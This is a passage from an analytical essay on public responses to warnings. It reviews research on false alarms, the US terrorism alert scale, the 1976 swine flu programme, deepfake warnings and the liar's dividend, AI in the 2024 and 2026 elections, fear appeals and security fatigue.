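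Some players saw the probability of freezing alongside the advice. In the 20% group, this raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average cost from $1,050 to $991. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, though that difference could be due to chance. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) concluded in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* that stating a probability improves people's decisions, while slightly lowering the false alarm rate does not. The results of Bolton and Katok's game were consistent with this conclusion.

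In an earlier version of the game, however, when the chance of freezing was about 17–23% and salting was worth the money, players who saw that figure salted less often than players who saw only a temperature. They apparently thought a one-in-five chance was too small to bother with, and warnings about rare disasters quote much smaller chances.

### False alarms and misses in a British experiment

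Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran a similar test online with members of the British public, and could separate the effect of false alarms from that of misses. In each of ten imaginary seasons, players saw a forecast probability of extreme weather and decided how many of 500 points to spend on protection. A forecast of 60% or more came with a warning. For the first nine seasons, each player was randomly given an accurate system, one that warned too often or one that warned too rarely. About 28% of the accurate system's warnings were false alarms, compared with about 57% for the system that warned too often. In the tenth season, everyone got accurate forecasts.

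Players who had experienced many false alarms offered less for protection after a warning, which is the cry-wolf effect, but behaved normally when there was no warning. Players who had experienced many misses offered more with or without a warning. They also paid less attention to the stated probability after a warning, which made them more likely to overspend on a doubtful warning. All these effects were small compared with that of the probability itself. Players who had experienced false alarms or misses still offered more when the forecast gave a higher chance of extreme weather.

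In one experiment, randomly doubling the false alarm ratio modestly reduced people's response. This is cleaner evidence than any of the tornado surveys, though the players risked only points, not damage to their homes. Neither experiment suggests that people stop responding to warnings altogether.

### The colour-coded terrorism alert

A warning system can also lose its effect without many clear false alarms. In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a scale of terrorism risk that rose from green through blue, yellow and orange to red. The national level never dropped below yellow. Officials raised it to orange five times by January 2004, and each time they lowered it without an attack. They used red once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

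The colour-coded alerts rarely came with instructions. Officials asked people to be vigilant and also to carry on as normal. In February 2003 they did suggest buying plastic sheeting and duct tape to seal a room, and comedians mocked the advice. When an orange alert ended without an attack, people could not tell whether it had been a false alarm, because the extra security might have deterred the attackers. The level never fell below yellow, so there was never a point at which people could judge the yellow warning to have been wrong. A review panel reported in 2009 that the public was at best indifferent to the system.

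The replacement, which began in April 2011, had only two levels, "elevated" and "imminent". Each alert had to describe a specific, credible threat, say what people could do about it and carry an expiry date. By December 2015 the government had not issued a single alert, because no threat had met this standard. It then added the bulletin, a looser kind of notice for general dangers, and officials went back to issuing vague warnings.

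### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

People often cite the 1976 swine flu programme as a false alarm that did lasting damage. That February an army soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and blood tests suggested that about 200 others had caught it. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people received one within about ten weeks. No pandemic came, and the government stopped the programme in December after reports that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later estimates put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

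It is hard to show how the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme affected later trust. When another swine flu spread in 2009, only about a quarter of Americans got the vaccine, and some commentators blamed memories of 1976. But much of the vaccine arrived after the autumn peak, and people under 33 hadn't been born when the first programme ended. Among Americans over 65, the share who had a yearly flu vaccination rose from about a third in 1989 to nearly two-thirds in 1997. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for that age group, surely helped by starting to pay for the vaccine in those years, but these people were old enough to remember 1976 well, and most still got vaccinated.

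The programme was more than a false alarm, because the vaccine itself made several hundred people seriously ill. A family that spends half an hour in the basement after a false warning has much less reason to resent the forecaster. In cost-loss terms, officials had wrongly treated C as almost zero for each person. The virologist Albert Sabin, who had first supported mass vaccination, argued during 1976 for making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. That would have kept most of the protection without requiring anything of the public in the meantime.

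### From tornadoes to AI

A tornado warning covers a specific place and time, and people there can see within the hour whether a tornado came. The counties in the south-eastern surveys had averaged about a dozen such warnings in five years. Warnings about AI misuse tend to be rarer and vaguer, and they take much longer to check. The Five Eyes statement of June 2026, for instance, has no set date after which it would count as a false alarm.

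This matters because the experiments that found a cry-wolf effect gave people quick and repeated feedback. The salt players learned by morning whether the adviser had been right, 60 times over. The public gets no such feedback on AI warnings. If the telephone survey is any guide, people will judge how often a source is wrong largely by how much they already trust it. Critics can then accuse a source of crying wolf before anyone knows how things turned out, as happened to Anthropic over Claude Mythos. Issuing fewer false alarms may do little to protect a source from that accusation, since hardly anyone keeps track of them.

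For the general public, warnings about AI misuse are therefore closer to the colour-coded terrorism alert than to the tornado siren. A standing message that AI-enabled attacks are a growing danger resembles a permanent yellow alert, with no expiry date and no recommended action, and people may well stop noticing it even if they never decide it is false. In 2011 the government replaced the colour codes with alerts that named the threat, the action to take and an end date. That format would suit a warning about a particular fraud, but it would rule out most warnings about what the next generation of models might do.

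Security staff are much more like people who live with sirens. They get frequent notices about specific flaws and can often find out within days or weeks whether attackers used them. LeClerc reviews earlier studies in which people who work with alarms, including trainee ships' officers and drivers, tended to respond more slowly or less consistently when there were more false alarms. If agencies mark every flaw that an AI model finds as urgent, and attackers never exploit most of them, staff will probably start deciding for themselves which notices to believe. CISA's three-day deadline for government officials could lose its force in this way even if the public never hears of it.

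All of this is inference from other kinds of warning. LeClerc thought his results might carry over to medicine and finance, where people also have to act on uncertain forecasts, and AI fraud doesn't look very different. A direct test would give people a series of AI scam warnings, only some of which came true, and then record who still agrees a secret word with their family after the next one. It would be much harder to reproduce the years that pass between real warnings.

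## Warnings about deepfakes and doubt about genuine evidence

An accurate warning about deepfakes can still do harm. A deepfake is a realistic computer-made video or recording of a person saying or doing something they never said or did. People who learn that deepfakes exist but can't identify them may begin to doubt genuine clips too. This can happen even if they still trust whoever warned them, so it is a separate harm from the loss of credibility that can follow a false alarm.

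Doubt about genuine evidence can do damage even when nobody exploits it. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, give two examples. When Donald Trump posted a video in January 2021 conceding the election, some of his supporters suggested it was a deepfake. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of trying to get high school cheerleaders thrown off their squad by faking a video of them vaping. The arresting officer had judged the video fake by eye, and forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had altered it.

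The liar's dividend, by contrast, requires someone with something to hide. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who coined the term in 2019, argued that the dividend grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. If they are right, a successful warning campaign helps liars. In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a leaked recording of himself as AI-generated and pointed out how easy it had become to imitate a voice. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) reports that the recording was genuine.

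Doubt about video may not help a politician who falsely calls a genuine recording fake, because people who doubt all video may also doubt his denial. He can also gain from a denial that few people believe if it gives his supporters something to say in his defense. Experiments on warnings and experiments on denials therefore answer different questions.

### Warnings and belief in real videos

Ternovski and colleagues tested warnings in two online experiments in 2020. For the first, they filmed an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They also made a deepfake of the speech. Each of 1,396 people watched one version, and about half saw a notice above it. The notice warned that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could convincingly show people saying things they had never said.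 It didn't identify the clip as real or fake.

Viewers then rated, from −3 to 3, how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The notice raised the average rating by 0.5 points among people who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 points among people who saw the real clip. That difference could be due to chance, but a useful warning would have raised the rating clearly more for the deepfake. Even without the notice, people couldn't tell the two versions apart.

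The second experiment used only genuine footage, a clip from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney, a Republican then running for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. A viewer might reasonably suspect a fake, because the position is unusual for a Republican. Among 1,925 people who knew Romney's party, the notice about deepfakes, though accurate, raised the share who called the clip a deepfake from 24% to 35%. It also cut the share who agreed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points, leaving some people with a false belief about his record.

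The harm from such a warning depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a warning makes people ten percentage points more likely to call any clip fake, roughly the effect in the Romney experiment, and that 10 of every 1,000 political clips they watch are fakes. The warning then leads them to reject one more fake and 99 more genuine clips. Believing a fake may be worse than rejecting a genuine clip, but it would have to be about 99 times as bad for this warning to do more good than harm. If half the clips were fakes, the warning would lead people to reject 50 more fakes and 50 more genuine clips, and the case for it would be far stronger.

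The experiments probably exaggerate the effect of any single warning. People saw the warning directly above the clip and gave their ratings straight afterwards, whereas most of the public hears about deepfakes in the news and may not meet a doubtful video until weeks later. But the public also hears such warnings repeatedly. In 2021 Ternovski and colleagues searched five popular American news sites and found about 11,700 articles that mentioned deepfakes, 62.5% of which used words such as "threat" or "danger". They cautioned that other ways of informing people might not have the same effect as the alarmist messages they tested.

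There is some evidence that other approaches work better. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher described a study in which written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot deepfakes of politicians. Someone who can tell fake clips from genuine ones has less reason to doubt both. But the skill may become outdated, as with the FBI's advice to look for distorted hands.

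Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, doubt that general scepticism has spread far outside the laboratory. They argue that people judge a clip largely by who is showing it to them, which experiments cannot measure if they leave out the source. People might react to deepfakes by relying more on outlets they already trust. Simon and Altay cite research in which alarming coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in printed news. If warnings mostly shift trust from anonymous accounts to newspapers, they may do some good.

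Reports from the Gaza war suggest that worry about deepfakes sometimes makes people doubt real news. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy* cites a 2023 New York Times article reporting that deepfakes had been uncommon early in the conflict, but that the idea that they were everywhere had undermined trust in the coverage. This is a journalist's observation, and people in a war have many other reasons to distrust what they see.

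Warnings about fakes can also change people's political views. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, had 596 Americans read an article that stressed the dangers of disinformation and 590 read one that also explained its limits. Another 604 read nothing. The alarming article made people see disinformation as a greater threat, increased their support for heavy restrictions on online speech and made them less satisfied with the state of American democracy. The balanced article lowered the perceived threat and had neither of the other two effects. Neither article changed people's support for democracy itself. The effects were small, but they came from a single article, and most people were already worried about disinformation.

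### What a false denial gains

The political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the effect of false denials in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician falsely called the story or video fake. One version of the reply appealed to the idea that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed the politician's opponents. The researchers gave no warnings about deepfakes.

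Among people who had read about the scandal, both replies raised support for the politician, on average by about a fifth of a standard deviation compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Bueno (2024) reports in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* that the benefit appeared across the political spectrum.

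The replies were much less effective when people had watched the scandal on video. Neither worked in February 2021. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, accusing opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the reply that appealed to uncertainty again had no effect.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno expected the false claims to reduce trust in the media, but generally found no such effect. The claims also did not consistently make people less likely to believe the scandal. Some people may have supported a politician for fighting back without believing what he said.

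The change between 2021 and 2022 is weak evidence that publicity about deepfakes made the lie more useful. The share of people who had never heard of the technology did fall from 22% to 8% over that period. But the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and three of the four tests on video found no effect.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a much clearer benefit. In an online experiment in Germany in early 2024, 182 people watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, speaking with slurred speech. They were asked to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a reply, supposedly from the politician, that either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

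People who read the deepfake claim rated Phelan's leadership at 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 2.97 among those who read the apology. For Comey, the ratings were 4.07 and 3.01. The deepfake claim also made people more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video, but it had no effect on trust in the media.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The most important difference is that Schiff, Schiff and Bueno compared the lie with silence in their video experiments, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, which is bound to hurt his reputation as a leader. The German result could therefore arise even if calling the video a deepfake were no better than saying nothing.

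The study's own analysis supports this reading. The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points, but only about 0.20 of that, a sixth, came from greater suspicion that the video was fake. The rest came from something else, perhaps the absence of a confession.

The evidence also differed. Slurred speech is easy to fake by slowing a recording down, whereas an offensive sentence in a politician's own voice is harder to doubt. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half the American videos were somewhat familiar to viewers, and that people tend to believe what they have seen before. They also argue that deepfakes had become more realistic and better known by 2024. Their participants were mostly students judging foreign politicians, so party loyalty probably mattered little. The sample was also small, about an eighty-fourth the size of the American one.

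Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's denial and found that 91.4% expressed distrust, while only 1.9% believed him. Many commenters thought that AI could not have produced three people talking over one another with inside jokes and local slang. That was a sensible argument in 2023, but it gets weaker as models improve. Ardol's bad reputation also counted against him. People who comment on a post may not be typical of those who read it.

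In August 2024 Trump claimed that photographs of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI fakes. The Atlantic Council (2024) noted the irony that, after months of warnings about a surge of AI deception, people were calling a real image fake. The claim was easy to disprove because thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures. A secret recording with no witnesses would be harder to defend against such a claim.

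These experiments don't show that warnings create the liar's dividend, because the researchers varied only what the politician said. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that calling a written story fake worked at least as well as denying it. If an ordinary denial works almost as well, much of the benefit comes from denial itself, which politicians used long before deepfakes. Simon and Altay similarly doubt that AI adds much to "plain old lying". A direct test would warn half the participants about deepfakes, show everyone the same genuine scandal, and then have the politician call it fake to half of each group. If Chesney and Citron are right, the lie should work better on the participants who were warned.

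### A warning that did not lower trust

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning about a different danger, political persuasion by chatbots. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change their political views. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and concerned housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 and covered 15 political questions. Some participants first read a short notice that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

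The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%, a modest reduction of roughly 2 to 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this worked no better than the general warning.

Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by 0.8 points out of 100, a change small enough to be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2.4 points to a slight rise, so a large loss of trust seems unlikely.

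Orchinik and Rand did not measure whether people became more likely to doubt genuine videos, photographs or news reports, so their result doesn't contradict the one on deepfakes. They also didn't test whether the warning made people dismiss a chatbot that was telling the truth. Every participant talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, so suspicion was always justified. People gave their views straight after the conversation, so the study doesn't show how long the protection lasts.

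The experiments compare as follows.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternovski and colleagues | A warning about deepfakes | No warning | More people called real videos fake |
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | An alarming or balanced article on disinformation | No article | The alarming one raised support for restricting speech |
| Orchinik and Rand | A warning about persuasive chatbots | No warning | Chatbots changed people's views about half as much |
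| Schiff, Schiff and Bueno | A politician's false claim of fakery | Silence or, in one experiment, an apology or plain denial | The politician gained support after written reports, but rarely after video |
| Grohmann and colleagues | A politician's false claim of fakery about a video | An apology | The politician got higher leadership ratings |

### The forecasts for 2024

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many commentators expected AI to severely damage these elections. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* mentions predictions of a "disinformation nightmare". Simon and Altay collect others, including a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and the remark that anyone who wasn't worried wasn't paying attention.

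Earlier evidence gave some reason to doubt predictions of disaster. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments on 5,724 Americans in the autumn of 2020. Fake videos of politicians made people think worse of them, but so did other kinds of fake news and ordinary attack ads. Anyone who predicted disaster therefore had to believe that better technology or a larger number of deepfakes would increase the harm.

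Simon and Altay found very little AI-generated content. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained any. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In the United States, about 6% of the election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project involved AI. Meta reported that less than 1% of the fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during the year's elections was AI-generated. Most deception relied on older methods, such as real pictures with false captions.

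According to Government Technology, Turing Institute researchers had earlier examined more than 100 national elections held since 2023. They found AI interference in 19 and no clear sign that the results had departed from what polls predicted. But polls are often wrong by several points, so this method could miss a one-point shift, which is enough to decide a close election.

Simon and Altay argue that the year was quiet mainly because it is hard to change anyone's vote. They cite a combined analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. They accept that their evidence rules out only strong, measurable effects and that subtler ones may exist.

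One objection to their reading is the preparedness paradox. Companies and election officials took precautions, so the warnings may have helped to prevent the harm, and Simon and Altay concede that the alarm may have done some good. Comparing countries partly tests this objection, as the comparison with Italy did for the Y2K bug. AI companies and social media platforms presumably put less effort into protecting elections in Bangladesh than in the United States, yet by one estimate deepfakes made up only 1.9% of the content that Bangladeshi fact-checkers examined. Precautions are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

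The counts may also be too low, because they include only the fakes that someone noticed, and a good enough fake would pass as real. But if convincing fakes had swayed large numbers of voters, they would probably have attracted attention.

Others object that changed votes are the wrong measure. McKay, Tenove and colleagues, in *Harmful Hallucinations*, judged that AI threatened elections in 2024 by enabling deception, polluting the information people rely on and intensifying harassment, including through sexual deepfakes of women in politics. A candidate who withdraws because of harassment does not show up in a comparison of polls with results. These harms are a good reason to warn about AI in politics, but they don't justify the forecasts of Armageddon, which were about something much larger.

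The objection most likely to gain force is that conversation persuades people differently than advertising does. Orchinik and Rand cite several recent studies in which chatbots substantially changed people's political views. Researchers recruited the participants in those studies, however, whereas a campaign would first have to get undecided voters to talk to its chatbot. That could become easier as people turn to chatbots for ordinary information.

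The forecasts for 2024 overstated how much AI fakery there would be and how much it would damage the results. Most gave no probability, but the people who spoke as if disaster were certain should lose the most credibility. The forecasts may also have done harm. The Daily Beast quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's cybersecurity agency, who wrote in 2024 that it had become "too easy—even fashionable" to cast doubt on elections. People who expect AI to rig a vote already have a reason to reject the result, although the small effects Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured suggest that this happens slowly, if at all.

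### The 2026 midterms

Similar warnings returned before the November 2026 US midterm elections. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) noted that 2024 "was supposed to be" the first AI election, then warned about 2026. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quoted an Atlantic article about tests in which several chatbots produced realistic pictures of election fraud, such as a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

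Ahmed and Doyle repeated such tests on six image generators in October for the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, and found real safety improvements from only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). Ahmed also reported that most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, even ones they had made themselves (*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026). Like other tests of capability, these did not measure how many people would use the tools to deceive voters.

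This time campaigns did use AI a great deal. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material, most of which didn't disclose where it came from. Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reported that most came from Republican campaigns and showed Democrats in invented scenes. That spending is small beside the more than $15 billion cost of the whole 2024 election cycle, but it is too large to represent only a few isolated experiments. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) described attack ads with defaced Bibles and a board game that included a "Death to America" card.

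AI-generated political ads did not sway voters, according to Javaid (2026) in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, and he won. Republicans made most of the ads but lost heavily at every level. Republican strategists replied that campaigns were still learning how to use AI.

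Talarico's victory alone is weak evidence that the ads had little effect, since he might have won by more without them. Campaigns also chose where to run them, perhaps in races they were already losing. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with forecasts that fakes would swing elections. It is also a better test of those forecasts than 2024, when campaigns used much less AI material, and it fits the older finding that political advertising of any kind changes few votes. The warnings that campaigns would use AI fakes were right, but the warnings that the fakes would decide the outcome again look overstated.

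According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world, some of which published them. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found that written stories are the easiest kind of evidence to deny. If more readers learn that real news sites may carry articles by reporters who don't exist, politicians will find it easier to dismiss genuine damaging articles as fake.

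Before the midterms, Josephine Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worried people would not only fall for fakes but also start to doubt what was real. Election results can't show whether that doubt has spread. After the midterms, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions remained about how reliable and effective the technology is. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno showed people the same genuine video scandals in 2021 and 2022, so repeating their experiment now, after a campaign full of AI ads, would show whether people have become more likely to believe a politician who calls a real video fake.

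## Fear, helplessness and fatalism

People who believe a warning may still do nothing about it. Some find the subject too frightening to think about, and some become fatalistic, deciding that the harm will come whatever anyone does. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly over messages about smoking, drinking and disease. Many of them now use the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992.

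### Witte's model

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by stressing a threat. Witte thought that people who hear one first judge how serious the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or unlikely, they lose interest. If it seems serious and likely, they become afraid and then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out.

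When a warning frightens people, those who think they can protect themselves act against the danger, while those who think they can't try to get rid of the fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or getting angry with whoever raised it. Researchers call these responses danger control and fear control, according to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of fear appeals about alcohol. In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described the defensive reactions of inattention, hostility to the speaker and playing down the threat, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*.

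Suppose a grandmother reads that criminals can copy a relative's voice from a short recording and use it to ask for money. The threat seems serious and close to her because she has savings and her grandson posts videos of himself talking. If the article also recommends agreeing on a secret word, she may reason that a caller with a perfect copy of his voice still wouldn't know it, and that she can choose one with him on Sunday. She does so, and the next article about copied voices worries her less.

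Now suppose the article says only that the copies have become so good that nobody can hear the difference. She is just as frightened but can't think of anything that would help. A week later she tells a friend that the papers exaggerate, or that criminals wouldn't bother with someone like her, and she skips the next article on the subject. She may be worse off than if she had never read the first one, because the article she skipped might have mentioned the secret word.

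Even good advice can fail in this way. A man whose father has dementia may read about the secret word and conclude, correctly, that his father would never remember it. Efficacy is a belief about one's own situation, so the same advice can reassure one household and leave another feeling helpless. Under the cost-loss rule, warning people who can't protect themselves achieves nothing, and if Witte is right, it can also do harm.

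The model is hard to apply to warnings that may themselves be exaggerated. Researchers tend to count readers as defensive if they conclude that the risk is small or the message overdone. That is reasonable for smoking, where the danger is well established. But a person who dismissed forecasts of an AI "Armageddon" in the 2024 elections may have been avoiding her fear, or may have judged the forecasts correctly.

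### The health experiments

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles with 27,372 participants. In each experiment, researchers gave one group a frightening message and the other a less frightening one or none, then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The frightening messages were more persuasive, with an average effect of d = 0.29, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.29 standard deviations. About 61% of the people who got the frightening message were more persuaded than the average person in the comparison group.

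| Messages | Effect of the threat (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 248 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommending a one-time action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 | 166 |
| Very frightening, compared with moderately frightening | −0.05 | 21 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages without a statement about efficacy still did some good, and that no kind of message clearly backfired. Raising the fear from moderate to high gained nothing, although the 21 samples cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction. Messages that stressed only how terrible the harm would be changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, while those that also stressed the reader's own risk changed all three. People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually dwell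 on how terrible it would be.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had already reached a less favourable conclusion with much stricter criteria for including studies. They found only six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behaviour. In those six, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy helped only when threat was high (d = 0.71). When efficacy was low, the effect of threat was negative and almost statistically significant, according to ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Reactions to threatening health messages*. Peters, Ruiter and Kok concluded that nobody should use threatening messages unless a pilot study shows that the campaign raises efficacy.

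The two estimates are close when efficacy is high, at 0.43 and 0.31, but they differ for frightened people who doubt they can act. This is partly because the teams defined low efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted efficacy as low when the message contained no statement about it, though many of those readers presumably already knew how to get a vaccination or put on a seat belt. Peters and colleagues used experiments that had deliberately made efficacy low. They also counted only behaviour, while Tannenbaum and colleagues' larger analysis averaged behaviour with attitudes and intentions.

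Individual experiments disagree on whether a threat needs a statement about efficacy to work. Wong and Cappella, whose study is among those that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined, gave frightening messages to 555 smokers. The threat had a large effect on their intention to quit when it came with such a statement (d = 0.81) and no effect when it didn't (d = −0.01). In a smaller experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, which measured behaviour as well as intentions, the threat worked about equally well with the statement (0.52) and without it (0.59).

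Six studies are too few to establish that fear without efficacy does harm. The 248 samples don't settle the question either, because few came from experiments that varied efficacy, and comparisons between studies can reflect other differences, as Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledged. By 2018 the two camps broadly agreed that a threat does little for people who doubt they can act, but still disagreed about whether it harms them. For AI warnings, the safer reading is that frightening people without offering them an action probably achieves little, and that the evidence that it does harm is thin.

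Evidence about behaviour is generally scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, by Sato and Takasaki, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. In the 13 driving experiments in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, threatening messages frightened people a great deal but did not reliably change how they drove.

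People who write warnings seem to misjudge how audiences react to frightening messages. Ten Hoor and colleagues asked 93 students to guess how smokers and drinkers in two earlier experiments had reacted to booklets with either gruesome or mild pictures. Smokers who saw the gruesome pictures had rated their own risk lower and thought less of the booklet, but the students guessed the opposite. Even after the researchers told them the real results and explained why people become defensive, the students' guesses about a different booklet a week later had barely changed. The study is suggestive at best, because it was small and three researchers who doubt fear appeals helped run it or supplied its argument, but it would explain why officials keep using frightening language.

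### Messages of doom

Climate campaigners have similarly argued over whether messages of catastrophe motivate or demoralise people. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested this on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly gave each person one of 11 messages or exercises, or a passage from *Great Expectations* as a control. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" account of what climate change would do.

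Participants then rated their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about climate on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second one. The researchers paid for a real tree for every page they finished.

The doom message raised willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention tested. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. Among people who doubted climate change or were unsure about it, the message also reduced support for climate policies.

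People may have planted fewer trees because they felt helpless. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggested that planting a few trees might seem futile to someone who had just read about an overwhelming problem, but they didn't ask participants whether they felt that way. Participants may instead have run out of patience, since they had signed up for a 15-minute survey and the messages and exercises that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest. After the researchers adjusted for time, five of the 11 messages and exercises increased planting. The doom message was not one of the five, so time may not explain everything. The experiment is evidence that people made less effort, but only weak evidence that they felt helpless.

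Sharing a warning about AI fraud also takes one click, while agreeing on a secret word takes a slightly awkward conversation with one's family. An agency that judges its warnings by how far they spread will therefore tend to prefer frightening ones, even if those lead to fewer conversations. The climate result may not carry over exactly, because one person's trees make no visible difference to the climate, whereas a secret word protects the people who agree on it. That should make an AI fraud warning that mentions the word less likely to leave people feeling that action is futile.

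### Security fatigue

Too much advice can also discourage people, even if none of it is frightening. Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and colleagues at the US standards agency NIST interviewed 40 ordinary computer users for *Security Fatigue* (2016). The researchers hadn't set out to study weariness, but most interviewees brought it up, saying they were tired of passwords, updates and alerts. Some doubted they could protect their data when large organisations so often failed to protect theirs. Others thought nobody would bother to attack them, or that security was the bank's job.

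These are much like the defensive reactions in Witte's model, but they seem to come from the number of demands. A person may be able to follow each piece of advice but not all of it. Forty interviews can't show how common the feeling is or whether it led people to behave less safely. But the idea fits the health experiments, in which threats encouraged one-time actions about twice as much as repeated ones. Fatigue is more likely to undermine advice to question every call, picture and video than advice to agree on a secret word, which people do only once.

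A single security warning can still motivate people. *When information security depends on font size* reports an experiment with nearly 1,500 people, in which a prominent, threatening warning produced more fear and a stronger intention to take precautions than a mild one in less noticeable type. The effects were small, and the experiment measured intentions rather than behavior, so tired people may not follow through.

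One survey came closer to measuring resignation. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Joseph Turow and colleagues asked Americans whether they wanted control over what marketers learned about them online, and whether they had come to accept that they had little. More than half agreed with both statements. These people were resigned rather than indifferent, because they still wanted control they no longer expected to have. The survey was about privacy, and it can't show whether warnings had caused the resignation or people had noticed for themselves how little control they had.

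### Whether talk of catastrophe hides nearer harms

Some critics think that warnings about AI wiping out humanity distract from harms already happening, including misuse. *Big bang, low bar* reports that a 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If these critics are right, the public could be frightened about the distant future while being careless about present risks such as phone scams.

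Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's threat to human existence, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Everyone then rated outcomes that included present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

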